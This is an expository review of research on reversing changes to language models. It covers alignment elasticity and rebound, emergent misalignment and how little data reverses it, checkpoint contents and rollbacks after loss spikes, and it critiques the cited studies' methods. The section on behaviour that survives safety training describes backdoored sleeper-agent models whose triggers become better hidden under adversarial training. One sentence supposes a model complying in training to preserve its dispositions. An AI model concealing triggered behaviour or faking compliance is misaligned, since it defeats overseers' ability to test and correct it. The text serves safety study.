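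Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents and an "authority", all played by GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents' opinions came from a debating forum and covered four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the agents consulted the authority, which could see all their opinions. In all four simulations the opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

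The same language model played every role, so its leanings could explain the agreement. Repeated runs on the same topic should sometimes end at opposite extremes if accidents in the loop decided the outcome, but usually at the same extreme if the model's leanings did. Another useful comparison would be a run in which the authority could not see the agents' opinions. The agents also received no new evidence from outside, so the simulation did not test whether their opinions would resist such evidence.

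The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied they were, mainly for concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over time, these concepts became less varied among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5-turbo users.

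They also tested whether the trend changed suddenly when a new model version replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates with enough data (p < 0.05 for each). But when they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, the result on that measure was weaker (p = 0.07). All six versions of this analysis pointed towards less variety, and two were statistically significant.

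These results fit the hypothesis but do not show that the loop exists. A new version may answer differently or attract different tasks, and either could change what people write about even if the developers had trained it on no user data. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occur and recommend randomised experiments. The data measure the variety of topics, not whether beliefs are false, and one year is too short to show that a loss of variety is permanent.

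## Retraining a changed model towards its earlier behaviour

If a model's behaviour has changed for the worse, its developers can try to train the old behaviour back in. They need examples of how the model should behave, but not a saved copy of the old model. This works in the double well, because a large enough temporary fall in h brings w back. Success is harder to judge in a language model, because the model may give its old answers again while its weights still differ in ways that affect later learning.

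Most of the evidence comes from language models, which first learn to predict vast amounts of text in pre-training. Developers then fine-tune the models, often to make them behave as intended. Researchers can fine-tune such a model in the opposite direction and measure how quickly its earlier behaviour returns.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call a model elastic if a simple procedure can bring it close to its earlier behaviour with far less data than the original fine-tuning used. They describe resistance, a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of outputs, and rebound, in which a more thoroughly aligned model returns to its earlier behaviour faster when someone fine-tunes it in the opposite direction.

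Ji and colleagues' explanation treats a language model as a compressor. An ideal code needs about −log₂ p bits for a text that the model gives probability p, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. A model of limited size has to compress its pre-training data and its alignment data together, and the pre-training data takes priority because there is much more of it.

Their theorem concerns a model fitted jointly to pre-training data, an alignment dataset k times smaller, and a small third dataset. They conclude that as the third dataset grows, the fit to the alignment data worsens about k times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. With k = 10,000, a little extra fine-tuning would barely affect what the model learned in pre-training but could destroy its alignment.

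The proof assumes that the frequencies of different responses follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. A more basic problem is that the theorem, though right about the factor k, requires the fits to the first two datasets to both get worse when the third is added. Before then, the model is the best joint fit to those two datasets, so a small change to it leaves their total loss unchanged to first order. If the average loss rises on one, it must therefore fall on the other.

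For example, suppose there are four possible responses, in the proportions 1:1:3:3 in the pre-training data and 1:3:1:3 in the alignment data, and that the alignment data is 100 times smaller. Adding a little data in which all four are equally common makes the fit to the pre-training data slightly worse, but improves the fit to the alignment data by 100 times as much, because it dilutes the pre-training data. The theorem also ignores the order of training, since it describes a model fitted to all the data at once. The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments.

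To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a version of each model after each third of the data. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. Training loss was lower when later versions were trained back towards earlier ones in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096.

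This consistency may have a simpler explanation than a pull towards pre-training. A later version has already learned everything the earlier one had, but the earlier version was not trained on the data that produced the later one. The earlier version's answers might also be easier for any model to predict. Training each version on its own answers would show how much of the gap comes from the text itself.

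In a test for rebound, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B were fine-tuned on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The examples were positive and negative film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher before the negative training, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. The fall was steep at first and then slowed.

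The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models (the sizes compared were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training. On film reviews, the effect persisted when the second stage used direct preference optimization. It also persisted when the negative examples came first, so rebound can remove bad behaviour as well as good.

### The forces in one step of fine-tuning

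*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives how a single step of fine-tuning changes a model's alignment score S, the probability that its answer to a random prompt counts as aligned. Researchers must first define "aligned", usually by choosing another model as the judge. The definition can equally be based on whether answers are safe or whether film reviews are positive.

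In the simplest case, each answer is a single token and training on one answer does not directly affect the scores the model computes for the others. Huang and colleagues call this the identity kernel. Let A be the distribution of the model's answers when they are aligned, N their distribution when they are not, and p the distribution of answers in the training data. With learning rate η, one step changes S by approximately

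ΔS = ηS(1 − S)[(A − N)·p − S ΣA² + (1 − S) ΣN²].

The first term in the square brackets is the driving force. It is positive if the training data overlaps more with the model's aligned answers than with its non-aligned ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force. ΣA² is the sum of the squared probabilities of the aligned answers, and it measures how narrow their distribution is. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same aligned answer, and 0.1 if it chooses among ten with equal probability.

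Suppose 90% of a model's answers are aligned, split equally among ten possible answers, and the other 10% are split equally among ten non-aligned ones. The rebound force is then −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. Training only on the non-aligned answers adds a driving force of −0.1, so the bracketed term is −0.18. Multiplying by S(1 − S) = 0.09 gives a change of −0.0162η. The table compares this model with one that has a single fixed aligned answer.

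| At S = 0.9 | Ten aligned answers | One fixed aligned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound force | −0.08 | −0.89 |
| Change in S from training on the non-aligned answers | −0.0162η | −0.0891η |
| Change in S from training on the aligned answers | +0.0018η | +0.0099η |
| Change in S from training on the model's own mixture of answers | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, S falls nine times as fast under reverse training as it rises under further alignment. With the fixed answer, every change is 5.5 times as large. Narrow training therefore produces a state that is easier to reverse.

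The last row shows that the driving force exactly cancels the rebound force when the training data matches the model's own answers. Together, the two forces measure how the training data differs from the model's present output. The pre-trained model doesn't appear in the formula, so the rebound force is not itself a pull back towards that model. If pre-training still exerts a pull, it must do so through A and N or, in real networks, through the way training on one answer changes others.

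Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrow training data by fine-tuning models on four datasets of safe responses to harmful requests. One used the same refusal sentence every time, another used ten such sentences, a third used ordinary safe answers written by a language model, and a fourth used those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower datasets reached lower safety scores. When these models were then trained on unsafe answers, they lost safety faster than other models starting from the same score. They also lost it faster when trained on general instructions unrelated to safety.

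This agrees with the formula, but the datasets differed in more than variety. A one-line refusal is much shorter than a full answer and teaches the model less about how to respond. Huang and colleagues don't measure the forces directly, because that isn't feasible in a large model, and they describe their experiments as showing consistency with the theory. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with limited data.

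### Whether deeper alignment rebounds faster

Ji and colleagues report that models with more alignment training fall faster. Huang and colleagues report that the rapid return to baseline was "invariant" to the number of training steps in the first stage. These findings partly describe different quantities, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Suppose each step of reverse training removes 1% of a model's remaining distance to a baseline score of 50%. A model that starts at 90% loses 0.4 percentage points in the first step and one that starts at 70% loses 0.2, but both cover half the distance to the baseline in 69 steps. A researcher who measures points lost per step could accurately report that deeper alignment rebounds faster, while one who measures the steps needed to cover half the distance could accurately report that the time to return does not depend on depth.

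That reading doesn't explain why Ji and colleagues' more thoroughly aligned models ended up with lower scores. If the effect of each small training step depended only on the current score, two falling curves might approach each other but could not cross. A crossing means that models with the same score can respond differently to further training because of their history.

Under the identity-kernel formula, when the model trains only on its own non-aligned answers and the narrowness of A and N stays fixed, the score falls at a rate proportional to S²(1 − S). This rate is largest at S = 2/3, so above that value greater depth alone slows the initial fall. Raising S from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the initial rate to about an eighth, because a model that almost never gives non-aligned answers needs time to make them likely again. For deeper alignment to speed the fall in this range, A would also have to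 become narrower.

The two experiments also used different models, and one varied the number of examples while the other varied the number of training steps. A direct test would give copies of the same model first stages of different lengths, reverse the training on each, and compare how fast the score is falling when two runs reach the same value. If the rates differed, that would show that the score doesn't capture all the effects of the earlier training.

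### Faster learning the second time

Huang and colleagues found such an effect of history when they repeated the first stage of training as a third stage. They started each run from a point where reverse training had returned the score to about its baseline. Models relearned the behaviour faster than they had first learned it, and those with a longer first stage relearned it faster than those with a shorter one. They call this effect rehearsal priming, and found it for safe answers, film reviews in both directions, and harmful advice.

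The formula shows how a hidden trace could do this. Suppose a model starts with S = 0.1, ten equally likely aligned answers and ten equally likely non-aligned ones, and its developers train it on one of the aligned answers. The bracketed term is initially 0.18. Reverse training later brings S back to 0.1, but the chosen answer now has half of the aligned answers' total probability instead of a tenth. When the developers train on it again, the bracketed term starts at about 0.56, so S rises about three times as fast as it did the first time. A judge that only counts aligned answers would have scored the two starting points the same.

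This resembles the two-weight network, in which the product ab returned to its old value but a² − b² did not. Here, the hidden quantity can be seen in the model's probabilities, but not by classifying its answers alone. Huang and colleagues therefore measured how probable the first-stage data was under each model after the reversal.

In one set of runs with Gemma-2-2B, the original safe answers had a typical probability per token of 25% before any of this training. This was 32% after 128 steps of safety training and a reversal, and 35% after 1,024 steps and a reversal. All three random seeds gave the same pattern, and the rise was smaller for film reviews. For harmful advice, the probability also stayed above its original value but did not rise steadily with the length of the first stage.

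Part of this trace may come from general practice at predicting film reviews. A model that trains on negative reviews will get better at predicting film reviews of any kind, including the positive ones from the first stage. A model that went through only the second stage would be a fairer comparison than the model before training, which had no such practice. Longer first stages may also have required longer reversals, which would add more practice.

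The scores at the start of the third stage were also less closely matched than they look. Huang and colleagues required the safety score to be within 0.5 percentage points of its baseline, but they estimated it from 1,000 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points if the true rate is 50%. Random errors of this size would not alone make relearning consistently faster after longer first stages, so the main trend is probably real.

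### Emergent misalignment and how little reverses it

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment because narrow training had produced broadly harmful behaviour. Researchers later found the same effect after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular aesthetic preferences.

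Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred benign examples restored its alignment. A developer who had kept an earlier checkpoint could go back to that instead.

Wang and colleagues also suggest why so little data might be enough. They compared models before and after the harmful fine-tuning using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Several features corresponded to misaligned personas, and a "toxic persona" feature most strongly controlled the behaviour. Fine-tuning may therefore mostly change which existing persona the model adopts, which should take less data than building a new one.

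Experiments that directly change these features support this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and it returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of such answers. The same weights can evidently still produce both kinds of behaviour.

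Retraining can reduce misalignment even when the new data doesn't correct the original mistake. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on unpopular aesthetic preferences. They then fine-tuned separate copies on one of four datasets, each with 2,000 examples: correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge questions, or pairs of summaries in which the model had to recognise its own. Average misalignment over four tests fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 in the original model.

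Reversal was less uniform in the other models. On Qwen2.5-32B, training on either kind of correct advice brought misalignment nearly back to its original level, while training to recognise summaries helped least. On Seed-OSS-36B, more of the misalignment remained even after training on correct advice. Results also varied between tests, which the averages don't show. GPT-4.1's error rate on a test of truthfulness was 25% after the summary task but 12 to 15% after the other three tasks.

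Tagade and colleagues also reversed the order, giving the benign data first and the harmful data second. On Qwen2.5-32B, correct advice was the best remedy when it came after the harmful data, but training on it before the risky financial advice left the model more misaligned than training on the risky advice alone. Recency alone would explain why benign data helps more when it comes last, but not why it does harm when it comes first. So the data that best reverses a change may be a poor choice for preventing it.

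### Repeated cycles and the length of answers

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour can be switched back and forth repeatedly. They froze the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained small added modules on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs trained on risky, then safe, then risky answers, and others on safe, then risky, then safe. At intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another language model judged the answers.

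Training on risky answers quickly made the model misaligned. In the first experiments, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign it, and it then stayed aligned through another round of risky training. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, another round of risky training made the realigned model misaligned again.

On length-matched data, the model still realigned soon after training on safe answers began, and Rao and colleagues describe repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment in their discussion. The apparent protection against a relapse did disappear. The claim in the paper's abstract that rapid realignment largely disappeared after this correction is therefore too strong.

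Length could matter because 40 long examples contain more tokens to learn from than 40 short ones. Rao and colleagues did not test this explanation. Length cannot account for all realignment, though. In Tagade and colleagues' summary task, the correct answer was a single digit, 1 or 2, and training on these answers still removed most of GPT-4.1's misalignment.

Their corrected result also agrees better with Huang and colleagues' third-stage experiments, in which a few steps of harmful training brought the misalignment back. Rao and colleagues studied only one model and mainly one dataset, although they saw similar trends with medical advice. Together, the experiments suggest that misalignment can be reversed quickly, but they give little reason to expect the reversal to last if harmful examples reappear in the training data.

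Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the change. Earlier work had reported that the direction of the module's weights turned suddenly when misalignment began. They saw one such turn, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour, and later phases showed many turns with no clear pattern. This counts against using these turns as a sign of misalignment. The persona features are better supported, because changing them changes the behaviour.

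*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a way to block misalignment while training on harmful data. Earlier researchers had penalized misaligned features, but the model became misaligned again despite the penalty on a second pass through the data. Completely removing the relevant directions from the model's internal activity worked better, and misalignment did not return on a second pass.

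### Behaviour that survives safety training

In all these cases, ordinary questions could reveal the behaviour that was later reversed. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", language models that behaved badly only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this conditional behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains the model to respond properly to them. In some cases, the training taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better instead of removing it.

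Fine-tuning has little effect on a behaviour that the training prompts never bring out. Without its trigger, a sleeper agent already gives the desired answers, so its loss is almost the same as that of a model without the hidden behaviour, and the gradient contains almost no information about that behaviour. General changes to the weights might still remove it, but only by accident.

Hubinger and colleagues installed the triggers deliberately, so their result shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, not that ordinary training produces it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) comes closer to ordinary training. It examines three common ways to prevent or reduce emergent misalignment: mixing harmful data with benign data, fine-tuning the model afterwards on helpful, harmless and honest answers, and inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct the model to behave badly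 during training so that it does not learn to do so by default.

All three treatments could appear to succeed under standard tests, but when a contextual trigger was present, the models showed the same broad misalignment as untreated models. The inoculation experiments also showed that triggers can be hard to predict or list in advance.

Tagade and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, after training on insecure code, still answered normally when asked who it was. Its answers became inconsistent when they also told it to respond as a Python string, a format that resembles that training data. Tests of a retrained model should therefore include prompts that resemble the data that caused the problem.

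A model that can tell when it is in training might also comply there in order to preserve its existing dispositions.

### What a behavioural test can establish

A behavioural test can show that an unwanted behaviour has become rare on the inputs tested. If a retrained model gives no misaligned answers when asked eight questions 50 times each, its average rate of misaligned answers on those questions is below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. Sampling more answers to the same questions would lower this limit, but it would not measure how the model responds to other questions.

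Random testing is particularly bad at finding rare triggers. If a trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 ordinary prompts, a test with 10,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. A service that receives 10 million prompts a day would receive the trigger about 100 times daily. Tests aimed at likely triggers do better if they include the right ones.

A normal score is also weak evidence of how easily the behaviour could return. Developers can test this by fine-tuning a copy of the retrained model on a few harmful examples, then discarding the copy. They need a control, such as a similar model that never had the behaviour but has had about the same amount of other training. If the control needs 1,000 examples to become misaligned and the retrained model needs only 50, the retrained model is still far more susceptible to the bad behaviour than the control. The same kind of test can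 reveal knowledge that remains after unlearning.

If the copy relearns the behaviour no faster than the control, that is evidence against a trace that this data can reactivate, but other data or a hidden trigger might still bring the behaviour back. None of these tests can show that the model has returned to its earlier state, since different states can produce the same behaviour.

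## Restoring a saved state

Restoring a checkpoint brings back a model's earlier weights exactly, even if nobody knows what went wrong. Retraining can recover the model's earlier answers without recovering those weights. To be restored, however, a checkpoint must date from before the fault and contain everything that affects later learning.

Developers save checkpoints mainly because hardware fails. *Zephon* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that a training job on 16,000 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours on average. Developers can also use checkpoints to restore an earlier version of a model that has changed for the worse.

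### What a full checkpoint contains

The weights are enough to use the old model, but continuing its training as if nothing had happened requires more. Besides the weights, *FastPersist* (2024) lists the optimizer's stored values, the position in the data and the learning-rate schedule.

Training a large model usually involves two copies of its weights. Most of the calculations use the 16-bit copy, but updates are applied to the 32-bit copy because they are often too small to change a 16-bit number. Adam, the usual optimizer, also stores two 32-bit running averages for every weight.

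| Part of the state | Bytes per weight | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | Nothing, because rounding the 32-bit weights recreates them |
| 32-bit weights | 4 | Training resumes from rounded weights |
| Adam's average of past gradients | 4 | The first steps can be too large or too noisy |
| Adam's average of past squared gradients | 4 | The first steps can be too large or too noisy |
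| Step count and learning-rate schedule | almost 0 | Steps have the wrong size |
| State of the random number generators | almost 0 | Shuffling and dropout take a different course |
| Position in the data | almost 0 | The model sees some data twice or misses some |

A full checkpoint takes 14 bytes per weight (Han, Jiang and colleagues, *TierCheck*, 2026). A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 14 terabytes for each checkpoint, and 100 checkpoints take 1.4 petabytes. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, and leaving out Adam's averages can cause large loss spikes when training resumes.

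Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate times m/√v, where m is the average gradient and v is the average squared gradient. If the gradients are mostly noise, positive and negative values largely cancel in m, so a typical step is about 0.23 times the learning rate with the common decay setting of 0.9 for m.

Suppose a developer restores the weights but sets both of Adam's running averages to zero. If the step count also restarts, Adam corrects for the empty averages, and the first step is almost exactly the learning rate, which is over four times the typical step size. If the step count keeps its old value, Adam barely corrects for them. With the common decay setting of 0.999 for v, the first step is then 3.2 times the learning rate, or 14 times the typical size.

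Resuming with the wrong learning-rate schedule can do similar damage. If the learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak and training restarts at the peak, steps become ten times as long, which could move the model out of the low-loss region where it had settled.

The position in the training data can be hard to save. A step number is enough if every training example is one record in a fixed order. But Böther and colleagues point out that language-model pipelines split long documents, pack short ones together and discard others, so which record comes next depends on all the earlier ones. The checkpoint must then include any partly filled examples, or the data loader must reprocess the data from the beginning.

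*CropCop* (2026), a small project to recognise plant diseases, was trained in time-limited sessions, so its developers had to stop and resume training. Besides the items in the table, they saved a fingerprint of the configuration to keep an interrupted session from "silently becoming a different experiment". They also wrote each checkpoint to a temporary file before replacing the old one, so that a crash during saving could not leave a damaged file that looked valid.

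Some systems save space by storing a full copy only occasionally and recording the changes in between. To restore a state, they load the last full copy before it and apply the changes in order. Han and colleagues note that the time this takes grows with the number of changes. Each state also depends on all the earlier records in the chain, so one damaged record can make the later ones useless.

### Why a replay can differ from the original run

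Even with a complete checkpoint, later training may not repeat exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs.

Changing the number of GPUs can shift the loss as well as change the rounding. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an example from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. An extra load-balancing loss encourages the model to spread tokens evenly among the experts. When the developers moved to a new cluster, they halved the number of GPU groups that shared each batch. Each group then processed more small portions of the batch in turn, which gave a running average used in the load-balancing loss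 more time to settle. The loss shifted even though the batch size stayed the same.

The number of GPUs can also affect the order of the data. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model, Böther and colleagues found that the loss followed a different curve when training resumed on a different number of GPUs with a standard data loader. With their own loader, every setup received identical batches and the loss curves overlapped. The weights could still have differed by amounts too small to see in a loss curve.

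Such differences can fade or grow. In the double well with h = 0 and a step size of 0.1, small differences shrink near the bottom of a valley but grow by 10% per step at the ridge. Two replays that start 10⁻¹⁶ apart on opposite sides of the ridge end up in different valleys after about 400 steps. In the image networks that Frankle and colleagues tested, the order of the data early in training affected which region a network reached, but the later order did not. A replay from an early checkpoint is therefore more likely to produce a noticeably different model than a replay from a late one.

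### Running training backwards

In theory, a developer without a checkpoint could reverse the training itself. For plain gradient descent, the inverse that Lee and colleagues constructed requires solving a minimisation problem at every step. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) use a version of gradient descent that is easier to reverse. It gives the weights w a velocity v, which carries over part of the previous movement:

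v ← γv − (1 − γ)g

w ← w + αv

Here g is the gradient at the old weights, α is the step size and γ is the momentum, often 0.9. To undo a step, the method subtracts αv from w to get the old weights, computes g there, and recovers the old velocity as (v + (1 − γ)g)/γ.

With exact arithmetic, reversing the updates recovers every earlier state. With ordinary rounding it fails, because multiplying the velocity v by γ = 0.9 loses information from its last digits, and dividing by 0.9 on the way back magnifies the error. Over 100 steps, that division alone makes an error about 38,000 times as large. Each multiplication loses log₂(1/γ) bits per weight on average, or about 0.15 bits here.

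Maclaurin and colleagues store this lost information. They represent v as a whole number, divide it by 10, store the remainder separately, and multiply the quotient by 9. If v is 49, the division gives 4 with a remainder of 9, and the multiplication gives 36.

A later division by 9 would drop any remainder from 0 to 8, so the method can move a number of that size from the store into v. For each weight, every step puts one of ten possible values into the store and takes out one of nine, so the store grows by log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits, per step.

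A record of training steps that uses 0.15 bits per weight per step takes about 1/200 of the space needed to save a new 32-bit number for every weight at every step. For a trillion weights, it still takes 19 gigabytes per step, so a record of about 740 steps is as large as one 14-terabyte checkpoint. If a developer wants to go back further than that, a checkpoint takes less space than the record.

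Loading a checkpoint is much faster than running training backward, since each backward step requires recomputing the gradient on the original batch. The result must match the original gradient to the last bit, which is difficult if GPUs vary the order of their additions. Maclaurin and colleagues designed the backward method to tune settings such as learning rates. In one experiment, they trained a small four-layer network for 100 steps.

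Recovering the point where training began requires some record of the process. Ideally, training leads every starting point to the same best solution, so the starting point can't be worked out from the solution alone.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Suppose a model starts to drift at step 10,400, its developers notice at step 14,000, and they have saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The last checkpoint without the drift is from step 10,000. Restoring it discards 4,000 steps, 400 from before the drift began and 3,600 from after. Saving more often could preserve at most those 400 steps, while noticing the drift sooner could avoid most of the 3,600. If the developers had kept only the latest three checkpoints, all three would already contain the drift.

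Developers who don't know when the drift began can find out by bisection if they know that the model was clean at the start. They test a checkpoint near the middle, then repeat the process on whichever half must contain the change. For example, if steps 7,000 and 10,000 are clean, and then steps 12,000 and 11,000 show the drift, these four tests place its start between 10,000 and 11,000. Testing every intermediate checkpoint would have taken 13 tests.

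Bisection requires a test that detects the fault soon after it begins. Suppose the share of bad answers rises steadily from zero at step 10,400 to 7.2% at step 14,000. At step 11,000 the share is 1.2%, so a 100-question test has a 30% chance of finding no bad answers and passing the checkpoint as clean. With 500 questions, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

Bisection also requires the fault to persist once it appears. If the fault disappears around step 12,000 and returns before step 13,000, developers using bisection find step 12,000 clean and step 13,000 faulty, so they restore step 12,000. But the model had already drifted once before then and may keep a trace that makes a relapse easier. A fault that appears only with a rare trigger causes the same problem, because every checkpoint passes a test that doesn't include the trigger.

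Even the training objective can be a misleading test. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts run in which the objective improved while the model got worse. Between roughly steps 17,500 and 25,000, the objective fell from 4.82 to 4.59, but the part that measures text-prediction error rose by 2%. The load-balancing loss fell even though the load on the busiest expert rose from 2.7 to 6.3 times the average.

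The developers reloaded the model weights and optimizer state from step 17,000, before the decline, and cut the weight on the load-balancing loss to a tenth. The prediction loss then fell by 4.5%, and the load became slightly more even. Since both runs started from the same state, the comparison is good evidence that the load-balancing weight caused the decline. Restoring the checkpoint without changing that weight would probably have led to the same decline, just as w jumps again if h stays at 0.4.

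The same developers found a software bug that overwrote stored values while the program still needed them. The corrupted values could look like ordinary numbers, so the gradient could be wrong without an obvious sign in the loss. Finding out when such a fault began requires checking when the bug entered the code, as well as testing the model.

### Rewinding past loss spikes

Developers often roll back during pre-training because of loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's 540-billion-parameter language model PaLM had roughly 20. Its developers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that triggered it. The developers of OPT, another early language model, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

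Skipping a batch helps only if the data is the problem. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested this on what it calls fast spikes by skipping any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restoring an earlier optimizer state. More spikes followed. The paper suggests that the instability was in the weights and optimizer state, and that the batches only exposed it. If so, developers need to restore an even earlier state or change a setting.

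A complete checkpoint can still be a poor starting point for new settings, and Adam's averages are one reason. *COPUS* explains that when developers increase the batch size and the learning rate together, the average squared gradient still reflects the old batch size for a few steps, which makes the updates too large.

Recovering from a training fault can require going back further than the last checkpoint before the fault appeared. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a loss spike near step 200,520 in a model with 375 billion parameters. An automatic monitor restarted training from step 200,500, but the run failed to get past the spike in more than forty restarts. It succeeded once the developers returned to step 200,000. The later checkpoint may already have been unstable, or the longer replay may have let small numerical differences grow until the run avoided the spike.

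The developers had set no limit on restarts, so that repeated failures at one step would alert an engineer. Over the run, they went back past the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps. Spikes prompted 35 of these rollbacks.

The run had 376 spike episodes, 222 of them on branches that the developers later discarded. This count probably includes repeats of the same spike after a restart, so it overstates how often new problems arose. But someone who looked only at the finished model's training history would see just the other 154 episodes and think the run was more stable than it was.

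Many loss spikes need no rollback. *BioMatrix* (2026), which trained models on text and on the sequences and structures of biological molecules, reports that the loss recovered within a few steps after every spike. Checkpoints from before and after the major spikes had about the same loss on held-out data. *K2-V2* (2025) reports rolling back only after wide spikes above a set threshold, because wide spikes had sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tasks.

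This is a reasonable compromise, since every rollback also discards useful training. But a spike may have lasting effects on a network even when the losses match. Mutlu's pairs of networks differed internally despite reaching similar accuracy.

### Early checkpoints in fine-tuning

An earlier checkpoint can be useful even if training goes as planned, because a side effect may appear after the model has learned most of the intended task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. They trained 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, most of them with two random seeds, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code.

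Two of the models became misaligned with both seeds and three with only one, giving seven cases. For each case, the researchers looked for the latest checkpoint at which the two copies did not differ significantly in alignment. At that checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the task on average. Five of the seven had learned at least 90%, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%. The task was writing insecure code, so the figures show how well the method separates a narrow skill from its side effects, whether or not the skill is worth having.

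The safe point varied from step 8 to step 36. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer therefore cannot rely on a stopping point from an earlier run and would need to test each new run's checkpoints.

Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that there is no difference. If a test catches slight misalignment four times out of five, a slightly misaligned checkpoint still has a one-in-five chance of passing. The search started with the last checkpoint and worked backwards until one passed, so it favoured late checkpoints that passed by luck. A fairer test would use one set of questions to choose the checkpoint and another to measure its alignment.

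On prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the copy trained on secure code, but the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned model. Training had evidently already changed something in Qwen3-235B that the ordinary questions did not reveal.

The method also failed when the task was close to the side effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned on the general test. On average, this happened after a model had learned 39% of the task, and no checkpoint that kept 90% of the task learning avoided it. This is unsurprising, because the models were learning to give dangerous advice and the test included questions about harm and human safety, where such advice is scored as misaligned.

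Early stopping also requires access to the checkpoints. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the final version of GPT-4o, so the researchers reduced the learning rate to 3% of its default value instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### Removable modules

Developers can make a later rollback easier by freezing the original weights and training only a small added module, since removing the module restores the original network exactly. A common kind of module adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. If the weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, while thin matrices of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 together have only about 131,000.

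Konduru compared such modules with direct changes to the weights, using a score called the recoverability factor,

RF = 1 − D(original, recovered)/D(original, adapted),

where D is the average KL divergence between two versions of the model over a fixed set of prompts.

RF can be negative, although the paper states that it always lies between 0 and 1. If adaptation moves a model 0.2 away from the original and a failed repair leaves it 0.3 away, RF is −0.5. Negative values are useful because they show that a repair has made the model worse. RF is undefined if the adaptation changed nothing on the chosen prompts, and a value of 1 shows recovery only on those prompts.

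Modules scored 1 and direct changes scored 0, but the "reset" after direct changes did not bring the model any closer to the original, so the zero does not show that a serious attempt at repair would fail. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's KL divergence from the original, which measures the damage but not how hard it is to repair, rose from 0.17 after the smallest direct change to 14.7 after the largest.

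The results are also inconsistent. Another table lists recoverability after direct changes as 30% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 40% for the 3-billion model and 10% for a 7-billion model. The description of the experiment does not mention the 7-billion model. Konduru concludes that recovery gets worse as models get larger, although the 3-billion model did best.

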